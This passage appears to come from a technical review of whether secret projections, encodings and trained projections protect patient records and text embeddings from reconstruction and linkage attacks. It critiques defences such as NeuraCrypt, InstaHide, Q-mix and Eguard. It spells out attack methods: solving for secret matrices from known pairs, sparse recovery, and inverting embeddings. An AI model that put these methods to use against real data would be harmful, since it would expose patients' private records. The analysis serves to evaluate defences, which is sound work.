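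With s = 10, m = 10,000 and β = 2, this gives 379 numbers and a probability of at least 98.5%. *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* (2010) gives a tighter bound, 2s ln(m/s) + 5s/4 + 1, which reduces the requirement to 152 numbers, again with high probability.

This is consistent with the algebra of Liu, Kargupta and Ryan, who are right that y alone cannot determine an arbitrary x, because a patient's list of codes is far from arbitrary. Two different records with ten codes each differ in at most 20 positions, so they can have the same y only if their difference, a vector with at most 20 non-zero entries, lies in the null space. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that a random matrix with on the order of 2s log(m/2s) rows approximately preserves the length of all such vectors, so it sends none of them to zero. The matrix therefore approximately preserves the distances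 between all possible sparse records, not only those in one dataset.

The theorem has several conditions, and some are easier to relax than others:

- The attacker must know P, or learn it from known pairs.
- Candès and Recht's guarantee is for a single record chosen independently of P, whereas a hospital would use one P for all its patients. *Sparse reconstruction by convex relaxation* covers this case, showing that one random matrix can work for every sparse record at once if k is on the order of s log(m/s).
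- The theorem assumes that y is exact. If the hospital rounds y or adds a little noise, the attacker can still recover x approximately from a similar number of measurements, as *Convex recovery of a structured signal from independent random linear measurements* (2014) shows. Since each code is either 0 or 1, rounding the approximate answer may then give the exact one. A later section covers larger amounts of noise.
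- The record must be sparse. For a patient with 300 codes instead of ten, the tighter bound rises from 152 numbers to 2,480. A panel of laboratory values is not sparse at all, and neither are most neural embeddings, so for those the attacker would have to use correlations or another kind of prior.

A hospital could also project to fewer numbers. *The Gelfand widths of ℓp-balls for 0 < p ≤ 1* (2010) cites a result that no method can recover every vector with s non-zero entries from fewer than 2s numbers, or 20 in this example. That limit applies when the non-zero entries can take any value, so it does not rule out recovering simple lists of codes from fewer numbers. It also doesn't prevent an attacker from recovering some of a patient's codes.

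### Known pairs reveal the matrix

If P is secret, an attacker can work it out from enough known pairs. Suppose they have m of them, and that none of the known inputs is a weighted sum of the others. They write the inputs as the columns of a matrix X and the released vectors as the columns of Y. Since Y = PX,

P = YX⁻¹

An attacker who knows the original and projected values for two patients can work out a secret projection of two laboratory values to one number. If the projection maps (1, 2) to 2.2 and (2, 1) to 2.0, its weights must satisfy p₁ + 2p₂ = 2.2 and 2p₁ + p₂ = 2.0, so P = (0.6, 0.8). If the hospital also adds a secret constant to every result, the same information about a third patient is generally enough to find it.

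Once the attacker has P, a rotation offers no protection, and Liu, Giannella and Kargupta give the formula for recovering all the other records. A projection to fewer dimensions still removes the null-space part of each record, but the attacker can now use correlations or sparsity to estimate it.

Fewer than m pairs can also expose some patients completely. In their 2008 survey, Liu, Giannella and Kargupta describe an attack on records that are weighted sums of the known inputs. Because the projection is linear, the released vector for such a record is the same weighted sum of the known released vectors. If those known vectors are linearly independent, the attacker can solve for the weights and apply them to the known inputs, which recovers the record exactly without finding P. They also note that a larger k preserves distances better but makes attacks with known pairs more accurate.

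An attacker who needs only good estimates can train a linear decoder from y to x instead. The decoder has only k weights for each value in x, so a few times k pairs may be enough, even if m is much larger. For the list of 10,000 codes, that could mean one or two thousand pairs instead of 10,000.

Kurilenko tested how much an attacker can learn before they have the whole matrix. The experiments reduced text embeddings to 192 numbers with PCA and applied a secret rotation. The attacker found the rotation that best fitted the known pairs, used it to undo the protection on other documents, and searched for each result among 10,000 unrotated embeddings.

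| Known pairs | Average cosine similarity to the true vector | Correct document ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 0.38 | 72.2% |
| 100 | 0.62 | 100% |
| 192 | 1.00 | 100% |

With 192 pairs, one for each dimension, the attacker recovered the vectors almost perfectly, as the algebra predicts. But 50 pairs were enough to identify most documents. Each recovered vector was still far from the true one, but the other 9,999 embeddings were usually even further from it. A linkage attack therefore needs far fewer pairs than there are dimensions.

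### A lower bound on error, and what it leaves out

Some protection seems certain, because a projection to fewer dimensions destroys the null-space part of the vector. Kurilenko turns this into a bound. Let π(x) be the projection of an embedding x onto the k directions that PCA keeps, written as a vector in the original space, and let x⊥ = x − π(x) be the part that is lost. If a decoder f can produce only vectors within the retained directions, then

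‖x − f(π(x))‖² ≥ ‖x⊥‖²

The proof uses Pythagoras' theorem. The decoder's error has a part within the retained directions, which a good decoder can reduce to zero, and a perpendicular part, x⊥, which the projection removed. The squared length of the error is the sum of the two parts' squared lengths, so it is at least ‖x⊥‖². If x⊥ is a tenth as long as x, every decoder of this kind has a relative error of at least 0.1.

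Kurilenko warns that the bound is "not an inversion-security theorem". Real attackers don't have to stay within the retained directions. They can propose any text as a reconstruction, and its embedding will normally extend into the discarded directions. They can also use their knowledge of typical documents to fill in some of what the projection removed. The bound therefore sets no minimum on the errors in the recovered text and doesn't limit how many names or medical terms an attacker can recover.

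Even a linear attacker can beat the bound when the projection is not PCA. If a hospital releases only the first of the two laboratory values, a decoder confined to the retained direction must estimate the second as 0, with an average squared error of 1. An attacker who predicts the second value from the first produces an estimate outside that direction and reduces the error to 0.19. With PCA, the best linear estimate already lies within the retained directions, so an attacker needs a non-linear decoder to beat the bound.

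The system Kurilenko tested had a design target of at least 0.10 relative error in the recovered vector, but Kurilenko describes this threshold as an engineering proxy, not a privacy guarantee. Kurilenko also found that random noise causing the same relative error could leave much more information about which documents are similar than the projection did. Two defences with the same error can therefore offer very different protection against someone trying to identify a document.

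## Do secret random projections and encodings protect patient data?

An attacker with enough known pairs can work out a secret projection matrix, as the previous section showed. Designers of encodings for health data have tried to address this weakness by assuming that few pairs will leak, drawing new random values for every patient, or replacing the matrix with a neural network that is much harder to solve for. Most of these encodings looked safe in their designers' tests. Other researchers have since completely broken NeuraCrypt, one of the best known.

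### Projected diabetes records

*Random Projection to Preserve Patient Privacy* (Anagnostopoulos, Angeletti and colleagues, 2018) considers a hypothetical group of candidates for a clinical trial. Researchers want to study the whole group before they enrol anyone, so the hospital publishes a random projection of all the candidates' records and keeps the projection matrix secret. Some patients later join the trial, and their original records become public. Each of these patients gives an attacker a known pair, an original record and its projection, to use against the patients who did not join.

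The data came from about 70,000 diabetes cases at 130 US hospitals, with roughly 50 features per case. The attack used only ten features because the method became too slow with more. The researchers projected these to k numbers, with k from 10 down to 3, and gave the attacker between one and k − 1 known pairs, so at most nine.

The attack searches for the record that makes the released numbers most likely. Suppose the attacker knows p pairs and wants the record x behind another patient's released vector. They write a candidate x and the p known records as the columns of a matrix X, and the matching released vectors as the columns of Y. If the entries of the secret matrix are independent draws from a normal distribution, scaled by 1/√k, the log-likelihood of the candidate is, apart from a constant,

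−(k/2) ln det(XᵀX/k) − ½ tr[Y (XᵀX/k)⁻¹ Yᵀ]

Here det is the determinant and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The attacker looks for the x that gives the highest value, using Nelder–Mead, a general-purpose search method.

The error was larger when the attacker had fewer pairs and when k was smaller. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues plot the errors without giving numbers, but describe the relative error as significant even at k = 10. They conclude that the attacker cannot, on average, learn anything useful about the other patients, and that random projection is robust if it reduces the number of dimensions and few records leak.

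The result at k = 10 does not support this conclusion. A random matrix with ten rows and ten columns almost always has an inverse, so the projection loses no information, and the error can only be high because the attacker doesn't know the matrix. The strongest attacker had nine pairs. With ten linearly independent pairs, they could have solved for the matrix and recovered every record without error.

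The formula explains why the search does so badly with fewer pairs. The candidate affects the likelihood only through p + 1 numbers in XᵀX, which are its length and its inner products with the p known records. An attacker with one known pair has two numbers to determine ten unknowns, so a vast range of records are equally likely and the search returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. With nine pairs there are as many numbers as unknowns, but the attacker can estimate them only roughly because each patient's released vector has ten entries.

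The method requires a limit of k − 1 pairs because the likelihood has no maximum once the attacker has k. Nothing in the clinical-trial scenario imposes that limit. If 50 people from the group enrolled, their records would probably be enough to reveal the whole matrix, even if it covered all 50 or so features.

The attacker in this test also knew nothing about patients. The search treats all values as equally plausible, so it could estimate a patient's sex, coded as 0 for male and 1 for female, as 0.4. A real attacker would consider only values that occur and would use the correlations between features. The paper describes age and sex as safe, but its error measures combine all ten features, so they cannot show whether the attacker recovered either one.

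The researchers report that reconstructions of longer records were very unlike the originals, and infer that such records are already safe from attacks of this kind. But the poor results reflect a weakness of the search method, which struggles with many unknowns. A computer can solve 50 linear equations in far less than a second. The study does give some reassurance about an attacker who has a few pairs and no other knowledge, but few hospitals could be confident of facing only that attacker.

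### An encoding described as irreversible

*Data encoding for healthcare data democratization and information leakage prevention* (Thakur, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method meant to let hospitals share intensive-care time series in an encoded form that nobody can reverse. The method cuts each signal, such as 48 hourly measurements of blood urea, into segments of four values. One version multiplies every segment by the same secret 4 × 4 random matrix.

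They acknowledge that a single pair of original and encoded data is enough to find this matrix. A 48-hour signal contains 12 segments, and any four linearly independent segments determine all 16 entries. They therefore do not consider the random projection irreversible.

Thakur and colleagues prefer a version based on a random quantum circuit. Each of the four values sets the angle of one quantum bit (qubit). The circuit then rotates the qubits by random amounts and links them, and the encoding is the expected measurement of each qubit. The researchers call this encoding theoretically irreversible, arguing that different qubit states can give the same measurement and that an attacker would have to work out both the circuit's layout and its random angles.

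These arguments do not cover an attacker who trains a decoder on known pairs of original and encoded segments, which requires neither the circuit's layout nor the state of the qubits. The circuit applies the same rule to every segment, and one patient in the PhysioNet dataset has 44 signals of 48 hours, so one leaked record would supply 528 segments for training. The study's experiments measured what models could predict from the encoded data but did not test how well an attacker could reconstruct the original signals.

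Across three datasets, the quantum encoding reduced performance at predicting death or respiratory failure by 2% to 5% on average, compared with 12% to 22% for the random projection. Models trained to predict the patient's sex from the encoded data lost 14% to 24% with the quantum encoding and 26% to 33% with the projection. These are relative falls, so a model that predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.80 on the original data would score between 0.61 and 0.69 with the quantum encoding, which is still better than guessing.

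### Moving each value by a limited amount

Clinicians and engineers often need to check that individual records make sense, which they cannot do with the output of a quantum circuit. Wang and colleagues therefore designed transformations that keep intensive-care records readable. An AI research assistant called SciencePal proposed the transformations, and the researchers checked and attacked them.

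The hospital first standardises each variable, such as heart rate, across all its patients. It then changes the values while keeping the variable's mean and variance the same. A setting called α limits the change: no value may move by more than α standard deviations. The researchers tested four operations:

- T1 takes three consecutive hourly values, keeps their average, and rotates their deviations from it through a random angle.
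- T2 adds a limited amount of random noise to every value, then rescales the variable to restore its mean and variance.
- T3 reflects the whole column of values in a direction that the hospital keeps secret.
- Q-mix is an addition to T1 or T2. It shuffles the 48 hourly values from one intensive-care stay into a secret order, applies T1 or T2, and puts the values back in their original order. The secret order is different for every stay and every variable.

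The attacker knows how all of these work but not the random values that the hospital used. The evaluation protocol has three levels of attacker, with known pairs for none, about 0.01% or about 20% of stays. It also lists four aims, which correspond to reconstruction, linkage, membership inference and attribute inference. In most of the reconstruction tests, the attacker had pairs for about 20% of stays and trained a linear decoder that applies the same weights at each point along the series. The table gives the R² for reconstructed heart rate.

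| Operation | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| T2 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| T3 | Over 0.999 | Over 0.999 | Over 0.999 | Over 0.999 |

The researchers kept T3 as a failed control. It preserved almost every statistic they checked, including correlations between variables and patterns over time, but gave no protection. An attacker with pairs for only 0.01% of stays reached an R² of about 0.9 or more. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the decoder learning to undo the reflection, but it may not have needed to. In their checks on standardised data, T3 moved no value by more than about 0.04 standard deviations, so the attacker could have read the released values directly.

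T1 and T2 change the data noticeably, but limiting the changes helps the attacker as well as the clinician. If no value may move by more than one standard deviation, anyone who sees a released value knows the true value to within one standard deviation. Raising α loosens this bound, but even at α = 5 the decoder recovered more than three quarters of the variance in heart rate.

T1 also reveals some facts exactly. Suppose a patient's heart rate over three hours is 80, 86 and 92 beats per minute. Rotating the deviations by 30 degrees gives about 82.5, 82.5 and 92.9, but the average is still 86 and the sum of the squared deviations is still 72. An attacker with no known pairs can therefore calculate the patient's exact average for every three-hour block, and has only one unknown angle to estimate in each block.

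#### A reconstruction score of zero

Q-mix appears to protect patient data. With α = 1, it reduced the R² for heart rate from 0.83 to about zero with T1, and from 0.97 to about zero with T2. The results for glucose were similar. Attempts to match released records to the right patient among ten candidates also did little better than chance.

These results do not fit the operation the paper describes. T2 adds independent noise to each hour, so shuffling the hours, adding the noise and undoing the shuffle has the same statistical effect as adding the noise directly. At α = 1, the noise is at most half a standard deviation before the final rescaling. An attacker who used the released values as estimates, without any training, should therefore get an R² of at least about 0.75.

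The decoder may have failed because it ignored the released data and guessed the average every time. That would explain why its average error for heart rate was the same to four decimal places, 0.7786 standard deviations, with Q-mix and T2 and with Q-mix and each of two versions of T1.

The experiment may have left the values in their shuffled order. That could defeat a decoder that works hour by hour, but it would not explain the results for each patient's highest heart rate, which the attacker inferred with an R² between 0.08 and 0.11 with Q-mix, compared with 0.92 to 0.98 without it. Shuffling a list does not change its highest value, so the attacker could have taken the maximum of the released values and been close. The most likely explanation is a fault in the attack or in how the researchers ran it. Until someone repeats the test, an R² of zero is poor evidence that Q-mix protects patient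 data.

#### Stronger attackers

A non-linear decoder would probably recover more than the linear one did from T1 and T2. Heart rate usually changes gradually, and a neural network trained on other patients' records could use this to separate real changes from noise. The linear decoder worked on one variable at a time, but a neural network could also combine variables such as blood pressure and heart rate, which tend to change in related ways.

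The researchers designed their system to run every night, so an attacker might also collect several releases of the same stay. If the system drew new noise on each of 25 nights, the attacker could average the 25 versions and reduce the typical size of the noise to a fifth. Someone who stole the secret seed that the hospital uses to generate the Q-mix orders could regenerate every order.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge most of these gaps. They did not test powerful non-linear decoders, thorough linkage attacks or repeated releases. They also state that their transformations do not satisfy differential privacy, a formal limit on how much one person's data can affect a release. The "mathematical guarantees" in the paper's title mainly concern the mean, the variance and how far each value can move. These guarantees matter to people who want to analyse the data, but they put no lower limit on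 an attacker's error. With α = 0.5, the AUROC of a model predicting how long patients would stay in intensive care fell only slightly, from 0.70 on the original data to about 0.69.

### A secret neural network for X-rays

The 2021 NeuraCrypt paper proposed that a hospital could encode its X-rays using a neural network with random weights. The hospital would keep the weights secret and publish the encoded images with their diagnoses, so that anyone could train a diagnostic model on them.

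NeuraCrypt cuts each image into square patches and passes every patch through several random layers. It adds a secret vector that depends on the patch's position in the image, then applies one more random layer. Finally, it shuffles the patches into a new random order for each image. The weights and position vectors stay the same for the whole dataset.

NeuraCrypt's privacy argument starts from an ideal case, in which the hospital draws its encoder from a family of functions rich enough to hide the original data even from an attacker who has unlimited computing power and knows exactly how X-rays vary. An extreme example is a secret codebook that gives every possible image an unrelated random code, although no one could learn to diagnose anything from those codes. NeuraCrypt uses random neural networks to approximate a suitable family. The proof applies only to the ideal family, so it does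 not establish that the networks are private. The designers relied on experiments to support the networks' privacy, and published a challenge to encourage new attacks.

The challenge supplied 14,643 chest X-rays and their encodings in a random order, and asked attackers to work out which belonged together. Guessing would produce about one correct match. Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *NeuraCrypt is not private*, matched all 14,643 in less than six hours on one machine. Their attack improves a poor set of guesses step by step:

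1. The attackers build many random encoders of their own and use them to make pairs of patches and codes. They train two neural networks on these pairs to judge whether a code came from a given patch. The networks see only simple statistics, such as the mean and spread of the numbers, but they are right up to 80% of the time in a test where guessing would score 50%.
2. They combine the scores for all the patches in an image, which raises the accuracy above 95%. This still gives a poor first matching, because each X-ray has one correct encoding and thousands of wrong ones.
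3. They undo the shuffling. Two codes tend to be more alike if their patches came from the same position, because they share a position vector, so the attackers can put the patches of every image into the same order. They then match the images again and repeat the process until nearly all the matches are correct.
4. They train a copy of the secret network on the matched images. They encode every original X-ray with the copy and compare the results with the published encodings, which gives a perfect matching.

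The attackers in the challenge already had the original X-rays, which an outsider normally wouldn't. The result is still serious because the attack recovers the secret network as well as the matches, and an attacker could use the recovered network to train a decoder and use it against patients whose X-rays had never leaked. Carlini and colleagues calculate that about 60 pairs of images and encodings are enough to determine the network, since it has roughly 30 million weights and each colour image and its encoding provide about half a million known values.

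NeuraCrypt's encodings are also longer than the images. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, and its encoding contains 524,288. The encoding is therefore large enough to keep all the information in the image, unlike a projection to fewer dimensions. Extra random layers did not help either, because in tests on 10,000 everyday photographs, the attack matched every image whether the hospital's network had 2, 7 or 15 of them.

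Syfer, the successor to NeuraCrypt, appeared in 2022. It combines random layers, which again act as the secret key, with layers trained to make the encodings harder to match to their originals. Its designers measured privacy by "guesswork", the number of guesses an attacker needs to correctly match one image to its encoding. A perfect attack, such as the one on NeuraCrypt, needs one guess. X-ray classifiers trained on Syfer's encodings had an average AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.86 for those trained on the original images and 0.53 for those trained on images protected by adding noise to provide differential privacy.

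Guesswork is a stricter measure than the average number of correct matches because it depends only on the first patient the attacker identifies. However, Syfer's designers estimated it by training their own attacker, and NeuraCrypt had also withstood its designers' attacks before outsiders attacked it.

### What a useful encoding cannot hide

In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues asked whether a better design could avoid these failures. They studied instance encoding, in which a data owner encodes the training examples and others train an ordinary model on the encodings.

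Their practical example was InstaHide, a prize-winning method for hiding images. InstaHide blends each private image with another private image and several public ones, then randomly flips the signs of the pixel values. The researchers attacked a public challenge of 5,000 encodings made from 100 private images. They took absolute values to remove the effect of the sign flips, then trained a neural network to recognise when two encodings shared a private image. They used its results to group the encodings and solved for the image that each group had in common. The attack recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 images. A hospital that encodes the same scan many times with fresh randomness could be vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

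The theorems are more general, but they concern a less ambitious attacker. This attacker chooses two records with the same diagnosis, receives an encoding made from one of them, and must identify which one. Guessing succeeds 50% of the time, and the attacker's advantage is how far their success rate exceeds 50%.

One theorem covers any method of encoding a whole dataset of n records. If models trained on the encoded data do slightly better than chance on ordinary data, for a varied enough set of possible labels, some attacker has an advantage of at least

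(0.99 − 2δ) / (3n)

where δ is the probability that the training fails. For 10,000 records and δ = 0, this is about 0.00003, so the theorem guarantees the attacker a success rate of only 50.003%. It rules out perfect secrecy, but an encoding could satisfy it and still give very good protection in practice.

Under a second theorem, the attacker has a much larger advantage when the owner encodes records individually and the encodings are useful for many unrelated tasks. Suppose that recipients can predict 20 independent findings from an encoded X-ray, each present in half of patients, with 80% accuracy. An attacker who knows the true findings of two patients can use these predictions to work out which patient the X-ray belongs to. The predictions will match the right patient's findings on about 16 of the 20 and the other patient's on about ten. If the prediction errors are independent, choosing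 the patient with more matches will be right about 97% of the time.

The owner could instead design the encoding for a single task. At the extreme, a hospital could replace each X-ray with its diagnosis, which would make all patients with that diagnosis indistinguishable. But a hospital that can do this for new X-rays has already solved the problem it wanted a model for. A third theorem shows that if an encoding supports accurate predictions and hides the differences between patients with the same label, someone can efficiently extract an almost perfect classifier from it. In the researchers' example, if nobody can learn a classifier that is more than 95% accurate for a task, an encoding that made patients with the same label indistinguishable would allow only about 50% accuracy on the encoded data, which is no better than guessing.

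The attacks in the theorems on individual records can run the encoder on other records, but an outsider cannot do this when the encoder is a secret network, as in NeuraCrypt. In their paper on NeuraCrypt, Carlini and colleagues note that the earlier formulation did not allow private keys, and they analyse the private-key case separately. The argument about the 20 findings may still apply when the key is secret. If the hospital publishes encoded X-rays with labels for all 20 findings, an attacker can train the classifiers on those X-rays and use them on another encoded X-ray without learning the key.

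The theorems still allow several weaker kinds of privacy. An attacker may be able to tell two patients apart without reconstructing either X-ray, and Carlini and colleagues say their results do not rule out encodings that prevent reconstruction. An encoding could also serve one narrow task and hide most other information, or leave the attacker with an advantage too small to matter. The researchers did not prove a general result about reconstruction because its success depends on the distance between an original and its copy, and the right way to measure that distance varies with the data.

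## Does projecting a neural embedding stop its inversion?

Researchers have tested both fixed operations on neural embeddings, such as deleting some directions or rounding the numbers, and projections trained to make an attack fail. Either kind can sharply reduce what an existing attack recovers. Fewer tests let the attacker retrain on the protected embeddings, and the headline figures of those that do make them look more reassuring than they are. Most tests used film reviews, web text or ordinary photographs, so they are only indirect evidence about patient data.

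### Deleting the directions that carry a word

Pan and colleagues, who worked out from embeddings whether medical descriptions mentioned a certain body part, also tested a way to hide the word. The defender finds the directions along which embeddings change when the word is present, and deletes them. If the columns of a matrix V are these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the released embedding is

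e′ = e − VVᵀe

Deleting about 1% of the dimensions, or about eight directions in an embedding of 768 numbers, reduced one of their attacks to chance on most of the language models. It also lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points on the task the embeddings were meant to serve. In their scenario, software directs patients to the right hospital department, which it can hardly do without knowing which part of the body is affected.

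Such a deletion can leave information that a non-linear decoder can still use. Suppose, for example, that each embedding has two numbers. Among the notes that mention "chest", half have the embedding (1.0, 0.0) and half have (1.0, 0.8), while all other notes have (0.2, 0.4). The two groups' averages differ only in the first number, so the defender deletes it. The second number averages 0.4 in both groups, so a linear decoder fitted by least squares finds no difference between them. A small neural network could still learn that the second number is exactly 0.4 only when the word is absent. To check whether the deletion worked, the defender therefore has to train non-linear classifiers on the edited embeddings.

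The defender must also know in advance which words to hide. A hospital would want to hide thousands of diagnoses, drugs and names. If each word took up 1% of the dimensions and none overlapped, hiding a hundred of them would use up the whole embedding. Related words probably share directions, but then deleting one also damages others that the hospital may need. The method suits a defender who has one or two known words to hide, but it does not address reconstruction in general.

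### Mixing or shuffling the numbers

Chen and colleagues tested two operations that keep every dimension. The first, WET, multiplies each embedding by a fixed matrix and rescales the result to length 1. Its designers meant it as a watermark that helps the owner of an embedding service prove that someone copied its output, and they chose matrices that the owner can reverse. The second shuffles the embedding's numbers into a random order.

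The attack was ALGEN, with 1,000 leaked pairs. The table gives ROUGE-L scores for the reconstructions and the accuracy of classifiers trained on the protected embeddings. The two datasets, SNLI and SST2, contain no health data. The SNLI task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the SST2 task is to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones.

| Encoder and dataset | Measure | No defence | WET | Shuffled |
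|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, SNLI | ROUGE-L | 42.9 | 39.4 | 35.3 |
| | Accuracy | 63.0% | 63.0% | 63.0% |
| OpenAI ada-002, SNLI | ROUGE-L | 38.2 | 31.7 | 33.9 |
| | Accuracy | 74.5% | 64.5% | 72.0% |
| OpenAI ada-002, SST2 | ROUGE-L | 20.2 | 15.8 | 17.7 |
| | Accuracy | 92.0% | 91.0% | 91.5% |

Random vectors scored 12.4 on SNLI and 6.6 on SST2, so most of the leak remained. Each accuracy figure comes from only 200 test examples, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

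Shuffling should not have reduced the leak at all. From an unprotected embedding v, written as a row, ALGEN computes vW. If the hospital applies the same shuffle Π to every embedding, the attacker sees vΠ, fits a new matrix to the leaked pairs, and arrives at ΠᵀW. The translated vector is then

(vΠ)(ΠᵀW) = vW

which is what the attacker had without the defence. The measurements partly bear this out. For T5, the cosine similarity between the translated embeddings and the attacker's own was 0.9595 without the defence and 0.9599 with it. Similarity this high also implies that the attacker had fitted a new matrix, since the old one would have produced nonsense. It is hard to explain why the text reconstructed from such similar vectors scored about 7.6 points lower, and a hospital should not count on the difference.

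The same algebra applies to WET, apart from the rescaling, once the attacker has as many independent pairs as the embedding has numbers. The table's WET figures also may not show how the defence would perform in practice. According to an appendix, the researchers applied the matrix to embeddings that the attacker had already translated, whereas a real defender would apply it before release.

### Rounding the numbers

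Quantisation stores each number with less precision. Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* against Vec2Text, the attack that repeatedly corrects its own guesses. They scaled each embedding so that its largest number became 127, rounded every number to an integer, which needs only eight bits, and scaled the result back.

They measured reconstruction with BLEU, which scores the overlap in short word sequences between two texts from 0 to 100. To measure usefulness, they ran searches and computed nDCG@10, which is 1 when the first ten results are in the ideal order.

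| Dataset | BLEU before | BLEU after | nDCG@10 before | nDCG@10 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus (nutrition and medicine) | 63.1 | 20.7 | 0.246 | 0.245 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 56.6 | 24.2 | 0.261 | 0.256 |
| ArguAna (arguments) | 59.1 | 19.0 | 0.281 | 0.281 |
| FiQA (finance) | 38.5 | 16.0 | 0.207 | 0.206 |
| Quora (questions) | 35.9 | 27.3 | 0.844 | 0.844 |

This looks like an excellent trade-off, since reconstruction became much worse and search hardly changed. NFCorpus is about health, but it contains published articles rather than patient notes.

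However, Seputis and colleagues used the published Vec2Text models, which were trained on unrounded embeddings. They warn that an attacker who knew about the rounding could train a new model to allow for it. Rounding changes each number by at most 1/254 of the largest one, or about 0.4%, which suggests that this would work. The rounded embedding also has ample room for the text, since its 768 eight-bit numbers can hold up to 6,144 bits and 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 need fewer than 480.

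An attacker might not need to retrain, because they could round the embedding of each guess in the same way before Vec2Text compares it with the stolen one. A correct guess would then match exactly. The fall in BLEU therefore probably reflects how sensitive the existing attack is to small changes, and is weak evidence of how much of the text the rounded embedding still contains.

### Training a projection against an attacker

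Instead of choosing an operation in advance, a defender can train a network P to change the embedding in whatever way hurts the attacker most. Let C be the model that performs the useful task, such as predicting a diagnosis y, and let A be the attacker's decoder. The ideal version solves a minimax problem:

min over P and C, max over A, of E[ L_task(C(P(e)), y) − λ L_rec(x, A(P(e))) ]

E is the average over the training data, L_task is the task error and L_rec is the reconstruction error. The attacker chooses A to make L_rec small, which makes the whole expression large. The defender chooses P and C to keep the task error low while making even the best attacker's reconstruction poor. A larger λ puts more weight on privacy.

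Finding the best attacker for every version of P would take too long, so in practice the defender trains against an approximation, which may be a single decoder with fixed weights. That makes the problem much easier to solve, but the resulting defence may be worthless. Suppose an embedding is a patient's standardised creatinine, x, and the decoder returns its input unchanged. The projection could learn to reverse the sign and release −x. The decoder's average squared error would rise from 0 to 4, whereas guessing the average for every patient gives an error of 1. The task model would adjust to the reversed sign and lose no accuracy. The defence would appear to work by both measures, but anyone who trained a new decoder would recover every value exactly.

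For this reason, results against the decoder used in training are weak evidence about privacy. The informative test is to train a new attacker on P's output after the defender has fixed P.

### Eguard

Eguard is a trained projection for text embeddings. *Mitigating Privacy Risks in LLM Embeddings from Embedding Inversion* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version, and *Eguard* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents a revised one. The projection is a 24-layer Transformer whose output has as many dimensions as its input, so the method does not rely on reducing them.

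Eguard replaces the attacker in the minimax problem with an estimate of mutual information, which measures how much knowing the protected embedding ê reduces uncertainty about the text x:

I(x; ê) = H(x) − H(x | ê)

H(x) is the uncertainty about the text beforehand, and H(x | ê) is what remains for someone who has seen ê. The researchers first turn each text into a vector z with an autoencoder, because the estimate is easier to compute between two vectors. They then train a network S to give high scores to a text and its own protected embedding, and low scores to mismatched pairs. The estimate is

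I(z; ê) ≈ max over S of { E[S(z, ê)] over true pairs − log E[exp S(z, ê)] over mismatched pairs }

The projection is trained to keep this number small, with the full loss L_task + α I(z; ê) + β I_local. I_local is a second information estimate, meant to keep words and their antonyms, such as "hot" and "cold", distinguishable after projection.

The main attack used the language model GPT-2 as a decoder. The table gives results for embeddings from the T5 encoder. Leakage is the token F1 score of the reconstructions. Performance is accuracy, except for summarisation, where it is a ROUGE score for overlap with a reference summary. All the texts come from general-purpose datasets.

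| Task | Leakage before | Leakage after | Performance before | Performance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 93.9% | 4.8% | 94.3% | 93.8% |
| Inference between sentences | 96.5% | 5.4% | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Finding a matching question | 98.2% | 3.6% | 96.9% | 96.7% |
| Summarisation | 95.2% | 3.6% | 39.6 | 38.3 |

Replacing GPT-2 with larger language models, such as LLaMA 3, left leakage at about 4% on sentiment data. For three OpenAI encoders, leakage fell from 84–94% to 4–5%. Liu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining leakage to common words such as "the" and "is".

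The 2024 version also reports on attackers who have access to the defence. One trained a new decoder on protected embeddings and reached an F1 score of about 6% on the sentiment task. Another trained a network to turn protected embeddings back into the originals, and recovered fewer than 8% of tokens. These are the right kinds of test, and the results appear very strong.

#### Why the leakage is probably higher

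The summarisation result is difficult to reconcile with such low leakage. A decoder summarised texts from their protected embeddings and scored almost as well as it did from the original embeddings, so it must have been getting a good deal of the texts' content from the protected ones. An attacker could train a similar decoder to reconstruct the text itself, or simply use the summary. A good summary of a discharge letter would give away the diagnosis.

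The question-matching result supports the same conclusion. If a protected embedding can be matched to the right question in a bank of candidates 96.7% of the time, an attacker with a list of candidate records and access to the projection could probably use the embedding for a linkage attack.

Some of the scores also look too low for a competent attacker. On the inference task, the same attack scored about 23% against embeddings with heavy added noise. That noise had reduced task accuracy to 47%, where guessing among three answers gives about 33%. Much of the attack's 23% presumably came from the decoder's knowledge of what such sentences usually contain. An attacker who ignored the embedding might do about as well, so a score of 5.4% suggests that the main attack was badly matched to Eguard's output. The retrained attackers were tested only on the sentiment task, so their performance on the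 other tasks is unknown.

A fall in Eguard's estimate of mutual information does not show that the projection has removed information about the text. The projection is deterministic once trained, so a given text always gets the same protected embedding. Unless two texts share exactly the same embedding, ê identifies x, H(x | ê) is zero, and the true mutual information is H(x), just as it was before the projection. The estimate can still fall because it equals the true value only for the best possible S, and any weaker network gives a lower figure. Training therefore finds embeddings whose connection with the text is hard for S to detect, which may make attacks harder.

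#### PCA, truncation and other changes

Liu and colleagues also applied PCA, truncation and quantisation to the embeddings, but only to check whether Eguard would still work after changes that may occur in storage or transmission. By truncation they mean replacing negative numbers with zero, not cutting off the end of the vector. Performance on the sentiment task stayed stable after PCA or truncation. With quantisation, Eguard still protected more than 95% of tokens and accuracy remained above 89%. A hospital cannot tell from these tests whether PCA or truncation would stop inversion without Eguard.

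Eguard gave weaker protection and lower accuracy when trained on one encoder's embeddings and applied to another's. A hospital would therefore need to train a projection for each encoder. The network also has to be large, because a shallow one gave poor protection and accuracy. Training with Eguard took 1.6 to 3.4 times as long per batch as training without it.

### TrustCLIP

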